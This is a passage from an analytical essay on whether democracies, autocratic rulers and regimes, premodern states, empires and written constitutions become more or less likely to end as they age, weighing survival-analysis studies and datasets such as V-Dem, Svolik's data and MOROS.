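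These estimates depend on past relationships continuing. Treisman tested this by fitting simpler models, which used only income and state capacity, to data up to 1999 and comparing their forecasts with events from 2000 to 2018. The model using Polity ratings predicted 22 breakdowns, and 22 occurred. The model using V-Dem ratings predicted 19, and 40 occurred. Adding growth, democratic experience and other measures raised the V-Dem forecast to 46, so accuracy depended heavily on the rating and variables used.

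The age of American democracy is also disputed. In 2018 it was 218 years old by Polity's rating, 98 by V-Dem's, which starts after women won the vote, and 50 by V-Dem's stricter standard for a liberal democracy. The United States was therefore past the 52-year record by the first two measures but two years short of it by the third. Since most democracies older than 52 are also rich, the historical record cannot show how well age would protect a poor one.

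### Erosion and breakdown

A democracy can erode badly without breaking down. Erosion is a decline in what makes a democracy work well, such as independent courts, a free press and a legislature that checks the executive. Breakdown occurs only when the decline leaves the country short of the minimum standard for a democracy, which includes reasonably free and fair elections. Erosion and breakdown have different hazard rates, and age could affect each differently.

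Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, studied them as two stages. They counted an episode of erosion when a country's score on V-Dem's electoral index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 in total. Between 1900 and 2019, 96 episodes began over 4,374 country-years in which a democracy was at risk of one, a hazard of about 2.2% a year.

Of the 84 episodes of decline that had finished, only 19, or 23%, ended without breakdown. Multiplying the yearly chance that a democracy enters decline by the chance that the decline ends in breakdown gives an average hazard of about 1.7% a year, but the risk is much higher for a democracy already in decline than for a stable one.

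Economic development was linked to a lower chance of decline beginning, but not to a better chance of escape afterwards. Having democratic neighbours was linked only to a better chance of escape. Strong courts and a long experience of democracy were linked to both. The evidence on escape is thin because it depends on 19 cases. The measure of experience also covers a country's whole democratic past, so it does not isolate the age of its current period of democracy.

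Boese and colleagues object to calling any democracy consolidated, because the label is a forecast based largely on past survival. They give the example of Mali, which recovered from a disputed election in 1997 and seemed to be heading for its third peaceful transfer of power in 2012. A coup that March ended about twenty years of democracy.

### The declines of 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, March 2026) removed the United States from V-Dem's list of liberal democracies for the first time in over 50 years. The country's score on the liberal democracy index, which also runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of the fall came in 2025, when the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179.

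The score for legislative constraints on the executive fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues found only six larger one-year drops on the overall index anywhere since 2000. Five followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of power.

But V-Dem still rated the United States as an electoral democracy, so by that measure its democracy had eroded severely but not broken down. V-Dem also marked the country as close enough to the boundary that it might belong in the liberal group. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) likewise argues that the country had lost its liberal components but kept free and fair elections.

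The United States was nevertheless an older and richer liberal democracy than any that had previously lost that status. In Treisman's data, the oldest to lose it was Portugal in 2020, after 44 years, and the richest was Poland in 2016, with an income of about $25,000 per head. Income per head in the United States was about $55,000 in 2018.

Nord and colleagues also added Britain and Italy, two other established democracies, to their list of countries undergoing erosion, though Italy remained a liberal democracy. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. So many declines in the same period suggest that some of the risk comes from conditions at the time, which affect old and young democracies alike.

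Mauritius is a more direct challenge to the idea that age protects democracies. V-Dem recorded a breakdown there in 2023, after the government censored the media and harassed journalists. Counted from independence in 1968, its democracy was about 55 years old, older than any in Treisman's data that had failed without foreign occupation. However, the rating was close to the boundary, and the opposition won the 2024 election. By 2025 V-Dem again rated Mauritius a democracy.

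Recoveries like this help explain the difference between two findings. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of recent episodes of decline were later reversed, while Boese and colleagues found that only 23% of finished episodes avoided breakdown. Both can be true because a country can break down and then recover. In survival analysis, the breakdown still counts, and the restored democracy begins a new spell at age zero.

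The same would apply to Hungary. V-Dem dates its democratic breakdown to 2018 and still rated it an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, meaning that it held multiparty elections on unfair terms. That rating predates the parliamentary election of April 2026, but the 2018 breakdown still counts whatever the election result.

The American ratings for 2025 also left open whether the quality of elections had changed since 2024, because V-Dem re-scores it only in election years. When V-Dem announced the report, its founder, Staffan Lindberg, called the 2026 midterm elections a critical test. Verfassungsblog warned that a bill then before the Senate, which would require documents proving citizenship, could stop many eligible people from registering to vote.

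In November 2026 the opposition Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026). This is strong evidence against breakdown, because voters could still take control of the legislature away from the president's party. The result does not undo the erosion, and the new majorities, which take office in January 2027, may or may not restore the checks that weakened in 2025.

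### How far to trust the ratings

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise the report in a commentary printed with it. They defend the underlying data but consider some of the conclusions overstated, including the extent of the recent global decline. They also call the boundaries between regime types arbitrary because the categories divide a continuous scale, so two countries on either side of a boundary may differ less than two in the same category.

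This matters for hazard rates because a breakdown is counted when a country's score falls below the line for democracy. Nord and colleagues estimate that the world had 87 democracies in 2025, but the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95 given the uncertainty about countries near the line. A small change in experts' opinions can therefore produce a recorded breakdown without a real one. Old democracies tend to score well above the line, so they look durable even if their scores are no more stable than those of younger democracies. Treisman controls for the starting score for this reason.

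Experts' knowledge of later events can also distort the ratings. Treisman points out that someone who knows a democracy collapsed in civil war will tend to remember the year before as deeply divided. Warning signs will then look more reliable than they were at the time. Some ratings are also hard to believe. On one V-Dem measure, political polarisation was higher in the United States in 2020 than in Rwanda in 1994 or Germany in 1932.

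Polity recorded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, two years after the date of Treisman's estimate of a 0.04% hazard. Treisman rejects the rating as inconsistent with Polity's criteria and excludes it. Accepting it would mean counting a breakdown after more than 200 years, about four times the previous record. V-Dem recorded no breakdown that year. Breakdowns of old democracies are so rare that a single disputed rating can change the conclusion.

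### What one severe decline can show

The American decline does not refute Treisman's estimate of a very low hazard of breakdown, because no breakdown has occurred by V-Dem's measure. Even one breakdown would not be enough to refute it. If 30 rich, old democracies each had a hazard of 0.07% a year, we would expect about one of them to break down in fifty years.

The decline makes the estimate for 2018 out of date. In Treisman's V-Dem model, a fall of 0.1 on the electoral index multiplies the hazard by about 3.6. Nord and colleagues count an episode of erosion only after a fall of at least that size, and they include the United States among these episodes. A fall of 0.1 raises the earlier figure of 0.07% to about 0.25% a year, or 1 in 400, if nothing else has changed.

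The two-stage study suggests a far higher risk than Treisman's 0.25%, since 77% of finished episodes of decline ended in breakdown. The figures differ because they are based on different groups of countries. Treisman's estimate gives great weight to American wealth and experience, while the 77% comes from all democracies in decline, many of them young. Once a decline had begun, wealth was not associated with avoiding breakdown, which suggests that 0.25% is too low. Long experience and strong courts were associated with avoiding it, and the midterms showed that voters could still remove a majority, so 77% is probably much too high for the United States.

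A forecaster should also become less confident in the theory that age and wealth provide lasting protection. Suppose someone was 90% confident that the yearly hazard was 0.07% and 10% confident that it was 2%. If severe erosion is ten times as likely under the higher hazard, seeing it should cut their confidence in the lower one from 90% to 47%. A breakdown the following year would be far stronger evidence for the higher hazard.

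A decade without a breakdown would restore little of the lost confidence, because most democracies with a 2% hazard also survive any given decade. Confidence would rise only from 47% to about 52%.

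## Whether autocracies entrench themselves as they age

Elections let a democracy change its leaders without breaking down. Most autocracies have no such routine, so a forecaster has to track separately how long the ruler lasts and how long the regime lasts. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, define a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, that determine who becomes and remains leader, and they treat it as ended when those rules change substantially. Where written rules matter little, Djuve and colleagues look at the group that enforces the real ones, such as a junta or a royal family.

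Regimes often survive the fall of a ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) compared the ways autocrats leave office. When rulers left by any route other than death, including coups and civil wars, the regime was still in place a year later in 43% of cases, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*.

### A ruler's risk by years in office

Milan Svolik collected data on authoritarian rulers between 1946 and 2008. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, reports that the median ruler in these data lasted 3.5 years and that about 10% lasted 20 years or more. Those figures imply an average hazard of about 20% a year up to year 3.5, and about 10% a year from then until year 20.

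The way rulers lose power also changes with time in office.

| Years in office at exit | Share of exits due to coups |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 78% |
| 6–10 | 74% |
| 11–15 | 52% |
| 25–30 | 12% |

Coups must become rarer the longer a ruler stays in power, because the overall hazard of leaving office falls along with the share of exits caused by coups. The falling share alone could mean only that more long-serving rulers die of old age. Even if the overall hazard were still 10% a year after 25 years, the coup hazard would have dropped from roughly 15% a year to about 1%.

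McGovern's own data cover 149 rulers who took office between 1990 and 2014. Forty of them served less than a year. The hazard falls for about 14 years and then rises again, which McGovern attributes mainly to ill health. That late rise depends on only seven rulers who left office after 14 years or more, four of them because of poor health or natural death.

### How a ruler becomes harder to remove

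No ruler can govern without helpers, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) on this dependence. In their theory, a ruler rewards a coalition of supporters with money and privileges. A challenger can promise them more, but might drop them after taking power. The incumbent has already kept such promises, so supporters who expect the rewards to continue have good reason to stay loyal. However, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI systems could eventually do all the work an institution needs to survive, in which case rulers might no longer need helpers.

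In its simplest form, the theory predicts that rulers keep paying and never fall. To explain why many do fall, its proponents add economic shocks, which shrink the payments, and differences in competence. The theory also does not easily explain rulers like Stalin, who destroyed many of the people who had helped him to power and still ruled for decades.

One explanation, from Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, is that allies can restrain a ruler only as long as they can credibly threaten a coup. Some rulers take power from their allies step by step until that threat disappears. Svolik calls these dictatorships "established" and those in which allies can still threaten a coup "contested".

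McGovern explains why a purge can help a ruler even if it removes a useful supporter. Coup plotters have to secretly find one another, agree on a replacement and trust everyone to act. They usually rely on people who know members of several factions and can vouch for them. Removing such a person weakens the plotters even if nobody else changes sides. But the purge may anger the remaining allies, so the ruler's hazard should rise at first and fall later, much like that of an organisation that rebuilds its core.

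Rulers also tie the security forces to themselves, often by putting relatives or members of their own ethnic or religious group in command. Officers who would lose everything under a successor have a strong reason to fight to keep the current ruler in power.

All of this makes government worse. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, studied when African leaders dismissed their ministers. They found that leaders' concern for their own survival shaped ministers' careers, and that this helps explain why insiders are so often incompetent and short-sighted. A ruler may therefore lower the risk of a coup while making the state less able to cope with a rebellion or an economic crisis.

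### Entrenchment or ability

The hazard could also fall because less talented dictators tend to lose power sooner, leaving the more talented ones in office. *An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover* (Gallego and Pitchik, 2003) models a dictator who must spend enough on a small elite to stop it from staging a coup. The cost depends on export prices, which change randomly. When prices fall far enough, even a talented dictator cannot afford it and loses power. Less talented dictators lose power at higher prices.

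In the model, a dictator who has survived a very bad year is probably talented. Long-serving dictators have usually survived worse years than new ones, so the average risk of a coup falls with time in office. But among dictators whose worst year was equally bad, the model predicts the same risk after five years in office as after twenty-five.

If purges and loyal officers make a ruler safer over time, the longer-serving of two rulers who have survived equally severe crises should still have the lower hazard. Survival curves cannot show whether this is true. McGovern similarly criticises Svolik for measuring a ruler's accumulated power by time in office, which amounts to explaining long tenures by long tenures.

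Luck also matters. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) found that large oil and gas discoveries cut an autocrat's hazard of losing power by 30–50%. Rulers who stay in office longer have more chances of such a discovery, which would make long-serving rulers look more entrenched even if their control over the elite had not changed.

### Removing term limits

Abolishing a term limit is a visible, datable step towards entrenchment. *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer* (Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt, 2021) examines its effect using records of leaders from 1875 to 2015. The study includes democracies because some elected leaders dismantle democracy from within. Its main analysis covers 1,044 leaders, and reversal means the leader's removal from office.

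Leaders who removed term limits had 0.58 times the hazard of comparable leaders, a reduction of 42%. Maboudi and colleagues also describe this as an increase of more than 40% in time in office, but the two measures are different. If the hazard were constant, a 42% reduction would lengthen average tenure by 72%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that allows for a reduction of anywhere from about 17% to 59%.

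The harder problem is selection. A leader needs power to change the constitution, and that power, rather than the change itself, may keep the leader in office. Maboudi and colleagues try to adjust for this, but one of their measures of weakness is whether the leader eventually fell to a coup, assassination or civil war. That later outcome is little evidence of how strong the leader was when the term limit was removed.

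Leaders must also survive long enough to change the constitution. The study gives each leader a single value for the whole tenure, so it treats a leader who abolishes term limits in year eight as having done so on the first day. This is the same mistake as counting the years before an organisation joins a register as time at risk.

This method can make a useless reform look very effective. Suppose all leaders have a hazard of 10% a year, and everyone who reaches year eight abolishes the term limit, with no effect on the hazard. Those who abolished it would average 18 years in office and the rest about 3.5, a fivefold difference. Before any adjustments, Maboudi and colleagues also found a fivefold difference, about ten years compared with two. They also found that leaders who waited longer to change their constitutions stayed in office longer, as we would expect from this bias.

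A better analysis would count leaders as free of term limits only from the date of the change. The true effect could still be large, but it probably differs between types of regime. Altering term limits was associated with less than half the hazard in party regimes and almost three times the hazard in military ones, where fellow officers may be better able to punish a ruler who breaks an agreement. It had no statistically significant effect in personalist regimes, which revolve around one individual.

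### Ageing rulers and succession

A ruler's time in office and age can have opposite effects on the hazard. Tanaka (2017), in *Aging gracefully*, argues that allies become less loyal as a ruler gets old because they can expect fewer years of privileges and the next ruler may purge them. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire was dying of cancer in 1997 when the army declined to fight Laurent Kabila's advancing rebels. A clear successor whom the allies trust should reduce this disloyalty.

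Tanaka found indirect support for this. Between 1960 and 2012, autocrats became more likely to hold competitive elections as they aged, which Tanaka interprets as an attempt to manage the uncertainty. The pattern was clear in personalist regimes but absent in one-party regimes, which tend to have established rules for succession.

Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup attributes the rise mainly to better medicine and a lower risk of removal, and less to dictators coming to power later in life.

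When an old ruler dies in office, the regime usually survives. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012 and found the regime intact through the following year in 87% of cases. Frantz explains that the remaining elites are highly motivated to carry on as before. Even in personalist dictatorships, the regime survives about 80% of the time, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

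The gap between 87% after a death and 43% after other exits exaggerates how safe a ruler's natural death is for the regime. Many coups and rebellions are attempts to bring down the regime along with its ruler. Rulers who die in office are also those who were never overthrown, so their regimes were probably sturdier to begin with.

A 13% chance of falling within a year is high for a regime. Djuve and colleagues found that only 1–5% of regimes broke down in any year between 1880 and the First World War, even though they also count smaller changes as breakdowns. Succession is therefore dangerous, but most of a regime's risk comes from other years. If a regime's hazard is 3% in ordinary years and 14% in the year after a ruler's death, and a ruler dies every 25 years, the years after those deaths account for about a sixth of its cumulative hazard.

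Some regimes do end when their rulers die. Guinea's president Sékou Touré died in 1984 without an agreed successor, even though his party had held regular elections and legislative sessions for more than two decades. The army seized power, dissolved the ruling party and abolished the constitution.

### If dictators did not age

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, estimated how much longer dictators would rule if they stopped ageing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described using a survival model to remove the effect of age on a ruler's risk of losing power. The average dictator would rule about four years longer than the current average of roughly twelve. The gain is modest because most rulers lose power for other reasons before old age can remove them.

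The economist Bryan Caplan, an earlier guest, put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Stalin died in 1953, about 65 years before the interviews, so Caplan's figure implies an average hazard of only 0.3% a year. At 2% a year, the chance would be 27%. Stalin was far more secure than the average dictator, so Sandberg's average does not refute Caplan's estimate, but it does not support a hazard as low as 0.3% either.

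*Against immortality*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a stronger objection to relying on the average. One contributor suggests that perhaps 2% of dictators would find a way to stay in power for more than a thousand years. They alone would add about 20 years to the average, five times Sandberg's figure. No ruler in Svolik's data lasted much longer than 50 years, so the data cannot rule out such a group.

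Sandberg's calculation also assumes that the other risks stay the same. They could fall, because allies would no longer see a ruler's health failing and desert him, or rise, because ambitious deputies could no longer wait for him to die and might try to remove him instead.

### Whether old regimes rarely fall

Few autocracies reach old age, so few old ones will fall in any given period, whatever their hazard rate. If ten regimes over fifty years old each had a hazard of 2% a year, one would fall about every five years. The Soviet regime ended in 1991 after 74 years, and Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency in 2000 after 71.

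A regime's age also depends on which dataset is used. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz treat Iran's monarchy as a single regime from 1925 until the revolution of 1979, while Djuve and colleagues count a new regime after both the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. The Shah's regime was therefore 54 years old when it fell by the first count and about 25 by the second. Across the country-years that both datasets cover, the first has 487 autocratic and democratic regimes and the second has 925, so the average regime lasts nearly twice as long in the first.

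Djuve and colleagues regard young regimes as more fragile and allow for this in their models, but their published tables omit the size of the effect. Much of it could be sorting, in which fragile regimes fall early and durable ones remain, because countries differ greatly in how often their regimes change. The records, which start in 1789, contain 43 regimes for Mexico and 7 for Sweden. Earlier research reviewed by Maboudi and colleagues also found that single-party regimes and monarchies tend to outlast military and personalist ones.

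Gates, Hegre and colleagues (2006), in *Institutional Inconsistency and Political Instability*, expected strongly autocratic and strongly democratic systems to be the most stable, because the people who hold power under their rules want to keep them. The results of Djuve and colleagues support the implication that mixed systems are less stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most democratic, the risk of breakdown peaks at about 0.3, where the yearly odds are roughly twice those at 0. At 0.9 the odds are only about an eighth of those at 0, so full democracies are much less likely to break down than full autocracies.

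An autocracy that loosens its control and moves from 0.1 to 0.3 enters the most dangerous part of the scale, however old it is.

A regime's risk of breaking down also depends on the date. About 20% of regimes broke down in 1848, and nearly as many did in the years just after each world war. The regimes that fell in 1848 included very young ones and very old ones, such as the Habsburg regime in Hungary, which had lasted more than a century.

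### Violent origins

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), trace the durability of some of the longest-lived autocracies to how they began. Their cases include the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. Revolutionaries who seize power by force and try to remake society provoke violent resistance at home and often war with other countries. Some regimes don't survive this stage, such as the Khmer Rouge, which ruled Cambodia for less than four years before Vietnam invaded.

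The regimes that survive the conflict come out of it with leaders united by a common threat, and with an army and police force that the ruling party built. They have also destroyed the landowners, churches and old armies that might have organised an opposition. With these advantages, a regime can survive famines and economic collapse that would bring down an ordinary dictatorship.

If Levitsky and Way are right, age itself does little to protect a regime. A forty-year-old military regime would not have the protection of a forty-year-old revolutionary one. A revolutionary regime's own hazard does fall after its first wars, so this is partly true age dependence, confined to the early years. Sorting also makes the surviving revolutionary regimes more durable as a group, because those wars eliminate the weaker ones. The protection should fade when the veterans die and their successors have no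 memory of the fight.

### Syria, 1970–2024

Hafez al-Assad took power in Syria in 1970 through a coup within the ruling Baath party. When he died in 2000, power passed smoothly to his son Bashar. The regime then survived an uprising and a long civil war that began in 2011. By late 2024 it was 54 years old, and many observers thought it had won. On 27 November rebels launched an offensive from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

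Much of the army stopped fighting. The regime had protected itself well against a coup by putting relatives and members of the Assads' Alawite minority in key commands, but many ordinary soldiers were conscripts on tiny salaries. Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half only four days before Damascus fell.

Syria's main front lines had hardly moved since a ceasefire in March 2020, so the Assad regime's survival over the next four years revealed little about whether its soldiers would fight. Gallego and Pitchik's model implies that the worst crisis a ruler has survived is a better guide. That would also have misled a forecaster, because the regime had survived the worst of the civil war with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By the end of 2024 Russia was tied down in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, so the regime's allies could no longer rescue it.

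## Whether states, empires and constitutions age

The Syrian state outlived the Assad regime, and many states have outlived dozens of rulers and several forms of government. Researchers disagree about whether states become more likely to end as they age. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that ancient empires had a constant hazard. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk for premodern states rose over their first 200 years or so and then levelled off.

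### Two studies of premodern states

Arbesman studied 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using data that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. Their lifetimes fit an exponential curve with an average of about 220 years, which implies a hazard of about 0.45% a year at every age.

Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis to 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, drawn from a new database, Mortality of States (MOROS). They left out later states, partly because many still exist and partly because they thought modern states behave differently, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). They found a similar pattern among 291 polities in Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain. Luke Kemp, who worked on the study, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to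 collapse as time passes* (2025) that risk also rose with age when they excluded dynasties, which often end early because of succession disputes.

In both studies, a 400-year-old state is no more likely to end in the next year than a 250-year-old one. The studies disagree about young states, which in the larger study have what Scheffer and colleagues call "some benefit of youth" that fades over two centuries (quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024).

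An average lifespan of 200 years is not evidence that states age. A constant hazard of 0.5% a year, whatever a state's age, would produce the same average, and 37% of states would last longer than 200 years.

The levelling off doesn't show that old states stop weakening, either. Because of sorting, the average hazard could stay level while each surviving state's own hazard kept rising.

### Why 41 empires may be too few

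With a constant hazard and an average life of 220 years, about 15 of 41 empires should end in their first century. If the hazard in that century were a third lower, about 11 would. Chance could move the count by about three either way, so 41 cases can't reliably distinguish a constant hazard from a lower early one. Among 324 states, the expected numbers are 118 and 85, and chance would move the count by only about nine, so the difference would be much easier to detect.

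*Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution* (Nikitin and Volkova, 2016) shows the same problem in simulations. When the hazard rose by 19% with each doubling of age (a Weibull shape of 1.25), the tests detected the rise in only about 72% of samples of 100 lifetimes. They would detect it less often in samples of 41, the size of Arbesman's. His result is therefore compatible with a moderately rising hazard.

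### Missing states and uncertain dates

The larger study could be wrong in the other direction, by finding a rise that isn't there. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts an entry as a state only if its institutions could govern without relying on the ruler's charisma. An empire that fell apart when its conqueror died might not qualify, so the database may leave out some of the earliest failures, which would make young states look too safe.

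This omission probably can't explain a rise that lasts two centuries. Suppose every state has a hazard of 0.5% a year and the records miss four-fifths of the states that ended within 20 years. The apparent hazard would be about 0.1% at first and jump to 0.5% at age 20. The climb would last longer only if the records also missed many states that lasted a century or more.

Uncertain dates can have a longer-lasting effect. The end of the Byzantine Empire can be dated to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the crusaders' sack of the city in 1204, or the loss of much of the empire's territory in the seventh century. Suppose again that the true hazard is 0.5% a year, but that recorded lifespans are typically 50 years too long or too short. The apparent hazard would start at about 0.2% and approach its true level around age 100, because errors make some very short-lived states appear to have lasted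 for decades, and there are no lifespans below zero that errors could raise to take their place.

Scheffer and colleagues used both high and low estimates of the dates, which guards against consistent bias but not against random errors that affect both sets. Errors of this size could explain a rise over the first century, but not one that continues through the second.

Arbesman's data have their own dating problems. According to Nikitin's *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (2018), the list gives durations in tenths of a century, so an empire that lasted four years would round to zero. Rounding to the nearest decade matters little for the other empires, but the definition of duration matters more. Taagepera's later survey, *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured how long polities stayed above half their peak size. By that definition,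 an empire can end while a smaller version of the state survives.

Kemp acknowledges that the historians who supplied the MOROS dates had no common definition of a state's end. Some states ended in the collapse of a whole society and others in a coup that replaced the ruling family. Rome's change from republic to empire also counts as an end. Kemp wants future versions to separate collapses from changes of elite, since their hazards could change differently with age.

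### A larger set of empires

A newer study, Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), supports Arbesman. The lifetimes of 168 empires from the past five thousand years fit an exponential curve with an average of 298 years. Their median was 210 years, close to the 207 that such a curve predicts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, showed no significant departure from a constant hazard (p = 0.71). The standard test is too lenient when the average is estimated from the same data, but correcting for this would still leave the p-value well above 0.05.

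Ciliberti notes that a high p-value does not prove that the curve is exponential. The result also depends on two entries, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in India, which each lasted around 2,000 years. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the average, and here the standard deviation is 310 years and the average is 298. Without those two entries, the standard deviation falls to about 245 and the average to 277, which would fit a gently rising hazard. This isn't evidence that empires age, because removing the longest lifespans from any sample narrows its spread. Elam's dates are also disputed. Arbesman's list gives it 1,000 years, and MOROS excludes it.

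| Study | Cases | Hazard with age |
|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BCE to 600 CE | Constant |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states, 2000 BCE to 1800 CE | Rises for 200 years, then level |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires over five thousand years | Constant |

Other studies have found different patterns. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, reports that civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE followed Type I survivorship, the human pattern in which most deaths come late in life. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifetimes followed a power law, which implies a falling hazard. The rising hazard that Scheffer and colleagues found is the best-supported evidence of ageing, because it comes from the largest sample and appears in two databases. It still needs to be tested on states whose ends are all defined in the same way.

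Ciliberti also measured each empire's size over time by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived ones usually shrank during the last fifth of their lives. A ruler could not have used this as a warning, because the last fifth can be identified only after the empire has ended.

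### Why states might weaken

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several slow processes that could make states fragile: environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions, which enrich an elite at everyone else's expense.

Farming can exhaust the soil, so that a drought does more harm in a state's third century than in its first. But a new state on the same land inherits the damage, so soil exhaustion can explain the lower risk of young states only if the land recovers between states or new states begin elsewhere.

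In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and rules, which become more expensive while achieving less. This complexity belongs to the state itself, so a successor state can start without most of it. The argument resembles the liability of senescence in organisations.

*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models how inequality could lead to a state's sudden collapse. Factions in the model choose between accepting the existing order and mounting a costly rebellion. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can bring down the state once enough political inequality has built up. The model predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data and checked the model by varying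 its assumptions.

Kemp cites an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. The estimate doesn't show whether inequality rose as the empire aged or contributed to its fall.

Competition within the elite could also bring states to a crisis after about 200 years. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates states in Europe, Asia and Africa whose elites can outgrow the positions available to them. The first states take about 500 years to reach this crisis, but their successors take only about 200 because they start with larger populations. Only 30% of the simulated states end this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The simulation assumes that elite competition causes crises, so it shows that such competition could produce a 200-year cycle but not that it did so historically.

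More direct evidence comes from how societies recover from shocks. A system close to a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down. The Pueblo societies of the American south-west had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, on average 195 years apart. Yearly records of their building activity show that they recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before each crisis. Europe's first farmers showed the same pattern.

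This supports the idea that societies lose resilience before they collapse, but doesn't establish that age causes the loss. A young society could also slow down before collapsing, and an old one could remain resilient for centuries. Neither group of farmers was a state of the kind in MOROS.

The link between a state's age and any of these causes therefore remains a correlation at best. To test these causes, researchers would need to measure inequality, taxation or soil quality at several ages in many states, including ones that survived. They could then check whether these conditions worsen with age and whether controlling for them removes the effect of age. Kemp describes finding the causes as the next step.

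### The reigns of emperors

A Chinese dynasty could last for centuries, through many emperors. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that emperors' reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, or a hazard of about 6.9% a year. The length of a reign did not depend on the emperor's age at accession.

Haywood and colleagues explain this by saying that emperors were well protected. Ordinary threats fail, so only an exceptionally strong one can end a reign. If such threats arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the time until the next one has an exponential distribution. On this explanation, an emperor neither accumulates enemies nor becomes better protected over time, so his hazard stays constant, unlike that of the modern autocrats, which falls for about 14 years.

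The same team found constant hazards for Roman emperors, but Nikitin and Volkova applied new tests and rejected the exponential distribution that a constant hazard implies. The p-values were 0.001 to 0.002 for the 53 reigns from Nerva to Theodosius I, and below 0.0001 for all 76 reigns from Augustus onwards. Other standard tests gave mixed results for the 53 reigns. Nikitin and Volkova suspect that the original test was not sensitive enough.

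Rejecting an exponential distribution does not show whether the hazard rose or fell. Reigns were shorter during the crisis of the third century than before or after it, and pooling such periods can produce a non-exponential distribution even if each emperor's hazard was constant. The Chinese finding is stronger than the Roman one because it rests on 161 reigns and on extra tests designed to detect mixtures. Nikitin and Volkova did not retest the Chinese finding.

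### Constitutions by age

Written constitutions have clearer dates than ancient states. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) records 792 national constitutions since 1789. It counts a constitution as ended when another replaced it or the government formally suspended it. By the end of 2006, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force.

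Half of constitutions end by age 18, and only 19% reach 50. The average hazard is therefore about 3.9% a year up to age 18 and 3.0% from then until 50. This fall is modest compared with what people often have in mind when they call an old constitution entrenched.

The exact shape of the hazard curve is less certain. In the 2007 paper, the hazard peaks around ages 10 and 35, and constitutions do not become much safer until almost 50. In a passage from their 2009 book, quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the hazard peaks once, at 2.7% a year at age 15, and falls to 2% by age 50.

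*The Endurance of National Constitutions* also gives a median life of 19 years, which does not fit that curve. If the hazard never exceeded 2.7%, about 60% of constitutions would still be in force after 19 years. The two figures must come from different calculations, so the height of the hazard is uncertain, as is the number of peaks.

Sorting could explain much of the fall at later ages. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, and Haiti has had 24. Together they account for 7% of the total but very few of the old survivors. Constitutions adopted after 1945 have also been more fragile than earlier ones, even after controls for other conditions, and every century-old constitution was adopted before then.

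Even very old constitutions can end. Sweden replaced one in 1974 after 165 years.

### Amendment, inclusion and detail

Elkins and colleagues argue that most constitutions end because leaders replace or suspend rules that get in their way. A leader is less likely to do this if others will defend the constitution, or if amending it is an easier way to get what the leader wants.

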